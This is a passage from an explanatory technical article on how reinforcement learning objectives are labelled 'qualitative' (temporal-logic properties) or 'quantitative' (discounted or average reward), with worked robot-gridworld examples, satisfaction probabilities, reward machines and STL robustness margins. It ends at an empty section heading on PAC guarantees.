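# Qualitative and quantitative objectives in reinforcement learning

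## What makes an objective qualitative or quantitative

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, observes what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to do better on an objective chosen by its designers. Usually the designers assign a numerical reward to each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have also used objectives from formal verification, the part of computer science that deals with proving that systems behave correctly. These objectives are logical requirements, such as "the robot never enters the water", that any particular course of behaviour either satisfies or violates.

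Researchers often call logical requirements *qualitative* and reward objectives *quantitative*. These labels are useful but can mislead. When outcomes are partly random, an agent often can't guarantee that it will meet a logical requirement, so it maximises the probability of meeting it, which is a numerical objective. Conversely, "a reward of at least 100" is a requirement about reward that a policy either meets or doesn't.

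### A robot, a flag and some water

Yang's (2025) MIT doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, uses a robot on a grid of tiles as a running example. The robot starts in the upper left corner. One tile has a flag, some are water, and the designer wants the robot to reach the flag without stepping in the water. At each step the robot stays put or tries to move to a neighbouring tile. The floor is slippery, so an attempted move has a 0.1 chance of turning into a slip in one of the four compass directions.

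This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in the field. An MDP has a finite set of states (here, the robot's position), a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and action. How the robot reached a tile therefore doesn't affect where it slips next.

A *run* is a complete, possibly endless sequence of states and actions. A robot that reaches the flag and stops there still produces an endless run, in which the flag tile repeats forever. A *policy* is the rule that chooses the actions. It may use the full history so far and may choose randomly. Once the policy is fixed, the run depends only on chance, so an MDP and a policy together give a probability distribution over runs.

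To score a run with rewards, the designer gives each state s a reward R(s) and adds up the rewards along the run. An endless sum can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward once more per step. The discounted reward of the run s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.35. The main alternative to discounting for endless tasks is *average reward*, the long-run reward per step, which is not affected by the rewards from the first million steps.

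To score a run with logic, the designer writes a formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for properties of runs. Its operators include G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Yang writes the robot's task as F goal ∧ G ¬water, which requires the robot to eventually reach the flag and always avoid water. Operators can also nest. If the robot has a charging dock, G F dock requires it to visit the dock infinitely often, because at every moment another visit must still be to come. F G dock requires the robot to reach the dock at some point and stay there forever. No finite stretch of behaviour can show whether either formula holds. For example, a robot may return to its dock a thousand times and then never return again.

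LTL has gaps. It has no formula for "the robot is on the dock at every second step, and anywhere it likes in between", although checking this takes only one bit of memory. The *omega-regular* properties fill such gaps: they are the properties of endless runs that a finite automaton can recognise, and every LTL property is one of them. The usual automaton for the purpose is the *Büchi automaton*. It reads the run step by step, moves between a finite number of memory states, and accepts the run if it takes certain marked transitions, the accepting ones, infinitely often. (Some Büchi automata have a choice of moves, and then one successful way of choosing is enough.)

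Three memory states are enough for the robot's task. The automaton starts in "looking" and stays there until the robot reaches the flag or touches water. When the robot reaches the flag, the automaton moves to "arrived", where every further dry step is an accepting transition. If the robot touches water, before or after reaching the flag, the automaton moves to "wet", which has no accepting transitions and which it can never leave. So the automaton accepts exactly those runs in which the robot reaches the flag and never gets wet.

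*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposed the *reward machine*, a finite automaton that records relevant history and outputs rewards on its transitions. A plain reward function depends only on the current step, so it cannot reward a task like "coffee, then the office". Yang draws a reward machine for a small grid with a flag and water. It has the same three memory states as the automaton just described and tracks the same facts, but it is classed as quantitative and the automaton as qualitative. The two differ in their annotations. In the reward machine, the transition from "looking" to "arrived" gives a reward of 1, all others give 0, and none are marked as accepting.

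### A footnote from 2023

The clearest statement of the two labels, and of what is wrong with them, comes from Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. They use "qualitative" for logical constraints on long-run behaviour, which one writes in LTL or as omega-regular languages, and "quantitative" for objectives such as the discounted sum of rewards, which one writes as reward machines. (Their own proposal is a machine that has accepting transitions and rewards at once.)

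Hahn and colleagues partly withdraw this in a footnote to the published version, where they warn that the terms can mislead. They note that maximising the probability of satisfying a logical property "is technically a quantitative requirement", while finding a policy whose reward exceeds a given budget "can be considered a qualitative requirement".

Three of the same authors kept using the labels after the warning. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025), the section on reward machines has "quantitative objectives" in its heading, and the section on omega-regular specifications has "qualitative objectives". This seems reasonable as shorthand. But the footnote gives no argument for either half of its claim, and the two halves need different arguments.

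### A probability is an average of ones and zeros

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an objective as a rule that assigns a number, here called the *payoff*, to each run. It defines the value of a policy as the expected payoff, which is the average over all runs, weighted by their probability under the policy. Discounted reward fits this definition because each run has a discounted sum of rewards, which serves as its payoff.

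For an LTL formula φ, Yang and colleagues use the *indicator payoff*, which is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. The payoff takes only two values, so its expectation has only two terms:

expected payoff = 1 × Pr(the run satisfies φ) + 0 × Pr(the run violates φ) = Pr(the run satisfies φ)

The right-hand side is the *satisfaction probability* of the policy. The calculation does not depend on LTL and works for any property of runs that has a probability, including every omega-regular property.

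In a smaller grid, the robot has just two paths to the flag. The short path takes two moves along the water's edge, and one time in ten the robot ends up in the water and stays there. The long path takes six moves, well away from the water, and the robot always reaches the flag. Of a thousand runs on the short path, about nine hundred get a payoff of 1 and a hundred get 0, so the average payoff is about 0.9, which is also the probability of reaching the flag dry. On the long path, the average and the probability are both 1.

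An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying a logical property is maximising the expected value of a number, as a reward-maximising agent does. The number is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, though these values don't matter much. If the reward is instead 10 for success and −5 for failure, a policy that succeeds with probability p has expected reward 15p − 5, which ranks all policies in the same order as p.

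The same idea applies to automata. *Quantitative languages* assign a real number to each infinite word, whereas classical automata only accept or reject it. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2010) shows that Büchi automata are a special case. Accepting transitions get a weight of 1 and the others 0, and a run's score is the limit superior of its weights, which here is the largest weight that occurs infinitely often. The score is therefore 1 if accepting transitions occur infinitely often and 0 otherwise.

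The identity makes satisfaction probability an expected payoff, but it does not make the indicator payoff a discounted sum of rewards. The typical logical objective and the typical reward objective differ in how their payoffs depend on the distant future. Suppose two runs agree on their first n steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their discounted sums can then differ by at most γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + … = γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is less than 0.0003 when γ = 0.9 and n = 100. With the indicator payoff for "eventually the flag", two runs can agree for a million steps and their payoffs can still differ by the full 1, because one run later reaches the flag and the other never does. The words "qualitative" and "quantitative" do not describe this difference very well.

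Average reward is a slightly awkward case because, as Yang points out, its standard definition is a function of the whole distribution over runs and doesn't assign a score to any single run. That definition takes the expected total reward over T steps, divides it by T, and then lets T grow. Giving each run its own long-run average and taking the expectation of that fixes the problem. In a finite MDP, the two calculations agree for every policy that depends only on the current state, and some such policy is always optimal for average reward, so the difference matters little here.

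### Two questions instead of one label

The labels "qualitative" and "quantitative" conflate two separate choices. A designer has to decide whether to score each run with a yes or no or with a number. The designer also has to decide what to require of the policy, which produces many runs with different probabilities. This can be a *threshold requirement*, that some number reach a fixed level, or an *optimisation requirement*, that the number be as high or as low as possible.

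The two questions can be answered independently, which gives four combinations. The two paths to the flag illustrate all four. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the flag dry, and the discount factor is 0.9. The short path gives a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth, so its expected discounted reward is 0.729. The long path always gives 0.9⁶, or about 0.531.

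| | Each run gets a yes or a no | Each run gets a number |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy must reach a fixed level** | Reach the flag dry with probability at least 0.95. The long path passes (1); the short path fails (0.9). | Earn an expected discounted reward of at least 0.6. The short path passes (0.729); the long path fails (0.531). |
| **The policy must do as well as possible** | Maximise the probability of reaching the flag dry. The long path is best. | Maximise the expected discounted reward. The short path is best. |

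The reinforcement learning literature calls objectives in the left-hand column qualitative, and usually uses "quantitative" for those in the bottom right cell. The first half of the 2023 footnote points out that there are objectives in the bottom left cell, and the second half that there are objectives in the top right cell.

Software for probabilistic verification has kept the two questions separate for years, because its users have to specify an answer to each. One such program, PRISM, computes probabilities and expected rewards for a model such as an MDP. Its query language uses the letter P for the probability of a property and R for an expected reward, so the letter corresponds to the column of the table. The row depends on what follows the letter. PRISM's *Property specification* explains that a bound makes the query a yes/no assertion, such as "the expected time for the algorithm to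 terminate is at most 10". If a question mark replaces the bound, PRISM computes the number. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* describes the same two options for rewards, including the maximum over all policies.

The choice of row often makes little difference to computation. If you can determine whether some policy achieves a probability of at least λ, for every λ, you can find the best achievable probability by binary search. Ten such questions narrow it to within about 0.001. Conversely, if you know the best achievable value, you know which levels are achievable.

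An objective's row makes a considerable difference to the resulting behaviour. If the robot tosses a biased coin at the start and takes the short path with probability q, it reaches the flag dry with probability 1 − 0.1q, and its expected discounted reward is about 0.531 + 0.198q. Any q up to one half meets the requirement that the robot reach the flag dry with probability at least 0.95. A designer can use this freedom to pursue something else, such as raising the expected reward from 0.531 to 0.630. If the objective is instead to maximize the probability of reaching the flag dry, q must be 0. A threshold leaves a set of acceptable policies, and the choice among them depends on some further rule or on accident.

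### Where the budget goes

In the second half of the footnote, "a policy that provides a reward greater than a given budget" can mean that the policy's average reward over all its runs exceeds the budget, or that the reward of each run does.

Hahn and colleagues define the discounted reward of a policy as an expectation, so the budget most naturally applies to the average over runs. The demand then belongs in the top right cell of the table, because each run still gets a number and only the policy as a whole gets a yes or no.

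On the other reading, the yes or no comes earlier, when each run's discounted reward is compared with a threshold of, say, 0.75. "This run earns at least 0.75" is then a property of runs like any other, with an indicator payoff and a satisfaction probability. This moves the objective from the right-hand column to the left. In this example, LTL can even express the new property. Arriving after two steps earns 0.81 and arriving after three earns only 0.729, so a run meets the threshold exactly when it reaches the flag dry within two steps. The question about rows then comes up again, since the designer can ask for runs to meet the threshold with probability at least 0.8 or with the highest probability possible.

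The two readings lead to different conclusions about the same robot. With the floor at 0.75, no policy passes on average, since even the short path averages only 0.729, yet nine out of ten runs on the short path clear the floor. With the floor at 0.7, the short path passes on average, although one run in ten earns nothing. Someone who needs at least 0.7 and cares about individual runs should not be satisfied with an average above 0.7.

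Practical queries often have this form. One example in the PRISM manual is a query for the maximum probability that a system has lost more than ten messages by time T. The number of lost messages is a quantity, "more than ten" turns it into a yes-or-no condition, and the maximum probability of that condition is again a number.

Putting a threshold on a run's numerical value always gives a yes/no property, but that property need not be omega-regular, which is what "qualitative" usually means. One example is the property that a run's long-run average reward is at least one half, where each step's reward is 0 or 1. If a Büchi automaton with n memory states recognised this property, it would accept a run that alternates blocks of k ones and k zeros, with k larger than n, because the average is exactly one half. Within each block of zeros, the automaton would visit some memory state twice, because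 the block has more steps than the automaton has states. We could then add enough zeros to each block to repeat the loop between those two visits. The automaton would still take all its old accepting transitions, so it would accept the new run, even though the average is now below one half. Therefore, no finite automaton can recognise the property.

### The other meaning of "qualitative"

In probabilistic verification, "qualitative" and "quantitative" have different meanings than in this literature. The objective there is often already a logical property, and "qualitative" describes the question asked about its probability.

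*Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies robots that cannot fully observe their own state (the "PO" stands for "partially observable"). In the paper, *qualitative analysis* means determining whether some policy satisfies the property *almost surely*, that is, with probability 1. *Quantitative analysis* means determining whether some policy satisfies it with probability at least λ, for a λ strictly between 0 and 1. Both questions belong in the top left cell of the table and differ only in the level. One reason researchers treat level 1 separately is that certainty often depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

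The boundary varies slightly between papers. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee et al., 2025) also counts as qualitative the question of whether policies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, even if no single policy reaches 1. For example, suppose a robot must open one of two doors and can first listen for an unreliable hint as often as it likes. Each extra hint improves its odds, but no finite number of hints makes it certain, and a robot that listens forever never opens a door. The paper uses "quantitative analysis" to mean approximating the best achievable probability, which is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) also uses both terms for questions about omega-regular properties, in models where each transition probability is known only to lie within an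 interval.

Both meanings can appear in one paper. Asadi and colleagues also sort the objectives themselves into "logical" and "quantitative" ones, with discounted sums among the latter, so the word has one meaning in their title and another in their introduction. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes omega-regular languages as a way to express "qualitative" requirements, then recommends a type of automaton for both qualitative and quantitative analysis of those requirements. The 2023 paper with the footnote also uses both meanings. Hahn and colleagues first use "qualitative model checking" to find the states from which a policy can satisfy the logical objective almost surely, then "quantitative model checking" to compute the highest probability of satisfying it from every other state. It makes sense to analyse a qualitative objective quantitatively,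 since the adjectives describe the objective and the analysis respectively.

In PRISM's manual, a quantitative property is a query that returns the actual probability rather than checking it against a bound. The requirement that the robot reach the flag dry with probability at least 0.95 is therefore not quantitative in PRISM's terms, because checking it returns true or false. It is quantitative under Chatterjee and colleagues' definition, because 0.95 is less than 1, and qualitative in the 2023 paper's terms, because the underlying objective is logical.

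## Reaching a goal, scored by probability, by discounted reward and by margin

For the property "eventually reach the goal", whether satisfaction probability and discounted reward favour different policies can depend on the discount factor alone. Suppose there are two policies for the same robot. Policy A reaches the goal in 90% of runs, always at step 50. Policy B reaches it in 60% of runs, always at step 2. In all other runs, the robot never reaches the goal.

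A has the higher satisfaction probability, 0.9 compared with 0.6. For a discounted score, the designer gives a reward of 1 on first arrival at the goal and 0 at every other step. A run that first arrives at step T scores γ^T, and a run that never arrives scores 0.

| Discount factor γ | Policy A: 0.9 × γ⁵⁰ | Policy B: 0.6 × γ² | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.59 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.60 | A |

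The two scores are equal when γ⁴⁸ = 2/3, which gives γ ≈ 0.9916. Above that value, A scores higher. More generally, when γ is close to 1, γ^T is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)T, so the expected reward is roughly the probability of success minus a small penalty for late arrival. As γ approaches 1, the penalty shrinks until it only breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to succeed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for goal-reaching tasks with finitely many candidate policies. In these tasks, a single shortest-path policy stays optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The level from which this holds is called the *Blackwell discount factor*, and for a choice between A and B alone it is about 0.9916.

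Calculating the crossover requires the arrival times and success rates of both policies, which a learning agent doesn't know at the start. If policy A needed 500 steps instead of 50, the crossover would move to about 0.9992, and B would score higher at a discount factor of 0.999.

### No discount factor is safe in advance

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this difficulty. It considers a translator that is given a formula and everything about an MDP except its transition probabilities: the states, the actions, the starting state, and the labels that mark states as goals or hazards. The translator outputs a reward machine and a discount factor. The translation *preserves optimality* if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. The paper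 proves that no translation to discounted reward preserves optimality, even for plain reachability.

The counterexample has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting room and a dead end. The robot makes one choice, at the start. If it jumps, it lands on the goal with probability p and in the dead end otherwise. If it waits, it enters the waiting room, where at each step it stays with probability q and moves to the goal otherwise.

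1. Suppose the translator has produced a reward rule, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ. The translator doesn't know p or q, so this one rule has to work for all their values.
2. Set p = q = 1. Jumping now always reaches the goal and waiting never does. The rule must therefore give the jumping run strictly more discounted reward than the run that waits forever. Call the difference ε.
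3. Pick a step t so late that all rewards from then on are worth at most ε/2. Such a step exists because discounting makes late rewards negligible.
4. Lower q to just below 1. A robot that waits now reaches the goal with probability 1, because a small chance that recurs forever eventually comes up. But if q is close enough to 1, the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t, so it has collected the same rewards as in the endless wait. Compared with that wait, its expected reward gains at most ε/2 from the steps after t, and at most ε/8 from the rare runs that leave early.
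5. Lower p to just below 1, by so little that jumping loses at most ε/4. Jumping still earns at least ε/8 more than waiting. But it reaches the goal with probability p, which is less than 1, and waiting reaches it with probability 1. The reward selects the wrong action.

The error can be large. With a reward of 1 on arrival, a discount factor of 0.99, and a robot that leaves the waiting room with probability 0.001 per step, waiting scores about 0.089. Jumping with p = 0.1 scores 0.099, so the agent will jump, even though jumping fails nine times in ten and waiting never fails. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 raises the score for waiting to 0.91. But if the chance of leaving is then a hundred times smaller, waiting scores only 0.091 and the agent will jump again. Some discount factor is high enough for any given transition probabilities, but no single discount factor is high enough for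 all of them.

The proof never uses the fact that a reward machine has finite memory, so rewards that depend on the whole history fail too. Alur and colleagues note that a small change adapts it to safety. One way is to make the goal a forbidden state. With p = q = 1, the robot should wait, so the reward must favour waiting. If the waiting room then leaks very slowly, waiting leads to a violation with probability 1, while a jump still has a small chance of landing safely in the dead end. The reward continues to favour waiting. (Average reward avoids the problem for both properties, for example by paying 1 per step forever after the first visit to the goal.)

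The theorem applies only to translations that leave the MDP unchanged and must be correct for all transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues also describe translations from LTL with an adjustable parameter, such as the discount factor, that become correct once the parameter is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and in practice people set a large default value.

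Another option is to do without rewards and estimate the probability of reaching the goal directly, as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does. At each stage, its algorithm halves its guess for the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some stage on, but the user doesn't know in advance which stage that is.

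### Paying at the end of the episode

Many training runs have a deadline, which removes much of the difficulty. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies formulas in a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which "always" means "until the episode ends". The paper covers several agents that learn at once, but the points about reward apply equally to one. A finite automaton tracks the episode, and at the last step the agent receives 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this *terminal reward* is the satisfaction probability, by the same calculation as for the indicator payoff.

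If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting does not change the ranking of policies. All successful runs collect their reward at step H, so a policy's discounted value is γ^H times its satisfaction probability. Suppose both policies from the start of this section run for 50 steps and collect their reward at the end. With γ = 0.99, A still scores 0.54, but B now scores only 0.36. B scored higher than A earlier because it collected its reward at step 2.

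In practice, designers often end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails irrecoverably. The reward then arrives at different times in different runs, so discounting again favors early success. The deadline limits this effect. Since no success comes later than step H, the discounted value lies between γ^H times the satisfaction probability and the satisfaction probability itself. Adalat and colleagues conclude that a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the gap below ξ for every policy. The policy with the best discounted value then has a satisfaction probability within ξ of the best achievable. For H = 50 and ξ = 0.01, the discount factor has to be about 0.9998. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.39 in satisfaction probability, and choosing B over A loses 0.3.

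This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the robot in the waiting room has no deadline. A designer who has a deadline can also set γ = 1, since a single terminal reward keeps the return finite.

Terminal rewards also have drawbacks. The agent has to know how much time is left, because a detour that is harmless at step 5 may cause failure at step 45. It also gets feedback only once per episode, and if success is rare, that feedback is nearly always 0. Adalat and colleagues partly compensate for this by replaying each recorded episode as if the automaton had started in a different state, so that one episode gives practice at several stages of the task.

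### Discounting as a chance of breaking down

Policy A's score of 0.54 is also a probability. Suppose that before every step the robot breaks down for good with probability 0.01, whatever it is doing. It then survives to step 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Policy A reaches the goal before a breakdown with probability 0.9 × 0.605 ≈ 0.54, and policy B with probability 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59, so B is the better policy for a robot this fragile. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a breakdown at the 100th step on average, and 0.999 to one at the 1,000th.

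In general, if T is the arrival step and the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step,

Pr(arrive before the stop) = Pr(T = 0) + γ Pr(T = 1) + γ² Pr(T = 2) + …

and the right-hand side is the expected discounted reward for arrival. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, prove this for a process that has to reach a target set before it enters a forbidden one. They also point out that discounting affects the timing of successes only. A robot that falls into the water at step 3 earns 0, and so does one that falls in at step 300.

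The same idea works for any reward, not only for arrival at a goal. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) recounts an interpretation by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, in which the player receives only the reward of the state where play happens to stop. Play stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, so the expected payoff is 1 − γ times the usual discounted sum. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, one more step turns this into a yes/no event. When play stops in a state with reward r, toss a coin that lands heads with probability r. Then

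Pr(heads) = (1 − γ) × expected discounted reward.

The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so maximising the discounted reward is the same as maximising the probability of heads. For example, with γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 0.8 per step for 100 steps and then nothing has a probability of heads of about 0.507. A policy that earns 0.5 per step forever has a probability of 0.5, so the first is slightly better.

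One can build the coin into the MDP by adding two final states, heads and tails. At each step the process continues as before with probability γ, and otherwise moves to one of these states. The discounted objective is now "eventually reach heads", a reachability property. So discounted reward can be converted to reachability without knowing the original transition probabilities, but not the reverse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this construction changes the MDP and the translator in the theorem isn't allowed to. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation from LTL to rewards could succeed if it were also allowed to change the MDP.

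Scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1 can change the ranking of policies if runs end at different times. On endless runs, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. In an example from Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, a run ends when the agent reaches the target, for a reward of 1, or leaves the safe region, for a reward of −1. Every other step gives 0. Maximising the total reward then maximises the probability of success. If the designer adds 1 to each reward, every ordinary step gives 1 and the target gives only 2, so the best policy is to put off reaching the target for as long as possible.

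The breakdown interpretation also assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a single discount factor may misrepresent a process whose chance of ending depends on the state or the action. A robot that breaks more easily on rocky tiles needs a lower discount factor there. Alur and colleagues show how to reduce this case to one with a single discount factor. Suppose the factor is 0.99 on most tiles and 0.9 on rocky ones. The designer uses 0.99 throughout, sends the robot from a rocky tile to a permanent zero-reward state with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.09, and multiplies the rewards earned on rocky tiles by 1.1.

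Often, though, the system doesn't break down, and the designer chose the discount factor so that the learning algorithm would converge. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly introduces discounting because its update rule might not converge otherwise, and then interprets the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues. If the policy is then used on a robot that doesn't break down, the interpretation is still mathematically correct, but the agent has optimised for a hazard the robot doesn't face.

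### Scoring by margin

The reach-avoid method just mentioned scores a run by how far inside or outside the target and the obstacles the robot gets, a third way of scoring. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) does this systematically. Its formulas contain inequalities between measured quantities and have explicit time limits, for example "within 7 seconds, reach a point with x > 4 and y > 4". Besides true or false, each formula has a *robustness degree*, or margin, for each run. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compute it with these rules:

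- The margin of "x > 4" is x − 4.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

At the point (5.5, 4.5), the margins of the two inequalities are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin of "x > 4 and y > 4" is the smaller of the two, 0.5. A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. A run with a margin of 0.5 would still satisfy the formula after any disturbance that moves it by less than 0.5. The satisfaction probability doesn't include this information, which is useful for a robot with noisy sensors.

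But the average margin can be higher for a policy that fails more often. Suppose a robot has to stop inside a marked zone. Policy C stops 0.2 metres inside the edge in 95% of runs and 0.2 metres short of it in the other 5%. Policy D stops 2 metres inside in 60% of runs and 0.5 metres short in 40%.

| | Satisfaction probability | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
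| Policy D | 0.60 | 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 1.00 |

D has more than five times the expected margin, although it misses the zone in two runs out of five, because the large margins in its successful runs outweigh its failures. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) choose not to maximise expected robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

C and D show that the policy with the highest expected robustness does not always have the highest satisfaction probability. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) concludes that it does in the paper's own setting, and this is true in special cases. For example, if every run has a margin of either +c or −c, the expected margin is c(2p − 1), where p is the satisfaction probability, so both scores rank policies the same way. Aksaray and colleagues (2016) treat the two objectives as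 separate problems.

Margins also depend on how the designer writes the formula. "10x > 40" holds at the same points as "x > 4", but its margin is ten times as large. If a formula combines a distance in metres with an angle in degrees, the "and" rule compares the two numbers directly, so the choice of units determines which one the agent works on. The satisfaction probability does not depend on the units.

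### What partial credit does for training

Margins are attractive mainly because they help agents learn. Aksaray and colleagues trained a simulated agent to shuttle between two regions on a 16-cell grid, visiting each at least once in every two-step window. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent met this specification in 93.6% of test runs when trained on margins, compared with 73.2% when trained for satisfaction probability.

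So the margin-trained agent did better even at the other agent's objective. A success rate of at least 93.6% was evidently possible, but the first agent had not found a policy that achieved it. Aksaray and colleagues explain this by partial credit, since the margin is higher for a near miss than for a complete failure. An agent that receives only "yes" or "no" gets the same feedback for both, so it searches more or less at random until it first succeeds.

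The result is less informative about expected margin as an objective, because the agent wasn't quite maximising that. The learning algorithm, Q-learning, adds up rewards step by step, and a minimum or maximum over a run isn't a sum. Aksaray and colleagues therefore use exponential rewards, e^(50 × margin) per step for an "eventually" formula and −e^(−50 × margin) for an "always" formula. The largest term dominates such a sum, so its logarithm, divided by 50, is close to the desired maximum or minimum. Their proof then drops the logarithm because it is an increasing function, which is valid for comparing single runs but not for comparing averages over runs. Suppose that, for an "eventually" formula, one policy has a margin of 1 in every run and another has 1.1 in half its runs and 0 in the rest. The second has a lower expected margin, 0.55, but its expected exponential reward is about 74 times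 as high. The shuttle task uses an "always" formula, so the distortion goes the other way. The exponential penalises bad violations extremely heavily, which probably helped the success rate.

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) tried to keep the partial credit and limit the distortion by letting each basic statement take a value between 0 and 1. For a balancing pole, for instance, the value is 1 when the pole is upright and falls as it tilts. Their monitors combine these values with the same minimum and maximum rules and reward the agent at every step. They compared graded monitors with yes/no monitors on twelve standard tasks, using a separate score for how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training.

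| Task | Yes/no monitor | Graded monitor | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 43.4% | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

The gain is very large on Acrobot, where the agent almost never succeeds by accident. On Frozen Lake the graded monitor does slightly worse. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that on small grids the natural measure, distance to the goal, ignores obstacles, so it can lead the agent to places where its way is blocked. They say the size of the advantage depends entirely on how good a measure the designer can find. The completion score is also graded, so these figures don't directly show how often the agents satisfied their formulas.

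Bozkurt and colleagues keep satisfaction probability as the main objective and make only limited use of margins. They build a reward machine with timers from the STL formula and treat each measurement as slightly noisy. A robot exactly on the edge of a zone counts as inside with probability 0.5. This probability rises with the margin and, in their worked example, reaches 1 at half a unit inside and stays there. Policy C from the stopping example then scores 0.68 and policy D scores 0.60. Some trade-off remains, because a policy that stops 0.4 metres inside in 94% of runs and 0.4 metres short in the rest would score 0.85 and beat C.

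The experiments tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including several with robot arms. The agent had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left without leaving a safe interval. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Agents trained with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 on the easier version and came close to it on the harder one. Agents rewarded directly with STL margins did as well on only one of the five tasks in the easier version, and did much worse when the time limit was added. But those agents also had a different kind of memory, either a window of past observations or a recurrent neural network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

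A second comparison in the same paper does isolate the effect of the graded part of the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues also ran their reward machine without the simulated noise, so that each statement was either true or false. The satisfaction rates were about the same, but the margins were generally smaller. In these tasks, the automaton's memory was enough for the agent to learn to succeed, and the graded part of the reward mostly made successful runs safer.

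Each time limit the agent must track can take up an entry in a memory list, which the experiments capped at 50 entries. Once the list is full, the machine drops new entries and counts them as failures. The theory behind the rewards requires two discount factors, one for accepting states of the automaton and a higher one for the rest. For simplicity, the experiments used 0.99 for both, which can bring back the preference for early success that made policy B beat policy A.

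## Learning a satisfaction probability when one transition is rare

The choice of objective also affects how much an agent can learn from limited experience. Yang and colleagues show this with two almost identical worlds, each with a start state, a goal and a dead end. The agent has two actions, left and right. At the start, either action moves the agent with a small probability p and leaves it where it is with probability 1 − p. In World 1, left leads to the goal and right leads to the dead end, and in World 2 these are swapped. The agent can't leave the goal or the dead end.

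The objective is to eventually reach the goal. A robot that knows which world it is in can do this with probability 1, however small p is, by repeating the right action until it works. A robot that doesn't know has to experiment, and the two worlds look exactly the same until it has left the start at least once. The probability that this happens within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and the robot has 10,000 steps, this is

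1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the robot has watched nothing happen 10,000 times and can only guess.

The first move away from the start determines whether the robot succeeds, and the robot chose either left or right at that step. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy's success probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to exactly 1, even if the policy is random or depends on the whole history. So no policy can succeed more than half the time in both worlds, though one that tosses a fair coin at every step succeeds exactly half the time in each. After 10,000 steps, in at least one of the worlds, the learner therefore has at most a 50.5% chance of having found a policy that succeeds more than half the time.

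### What a PAC guarantee requires

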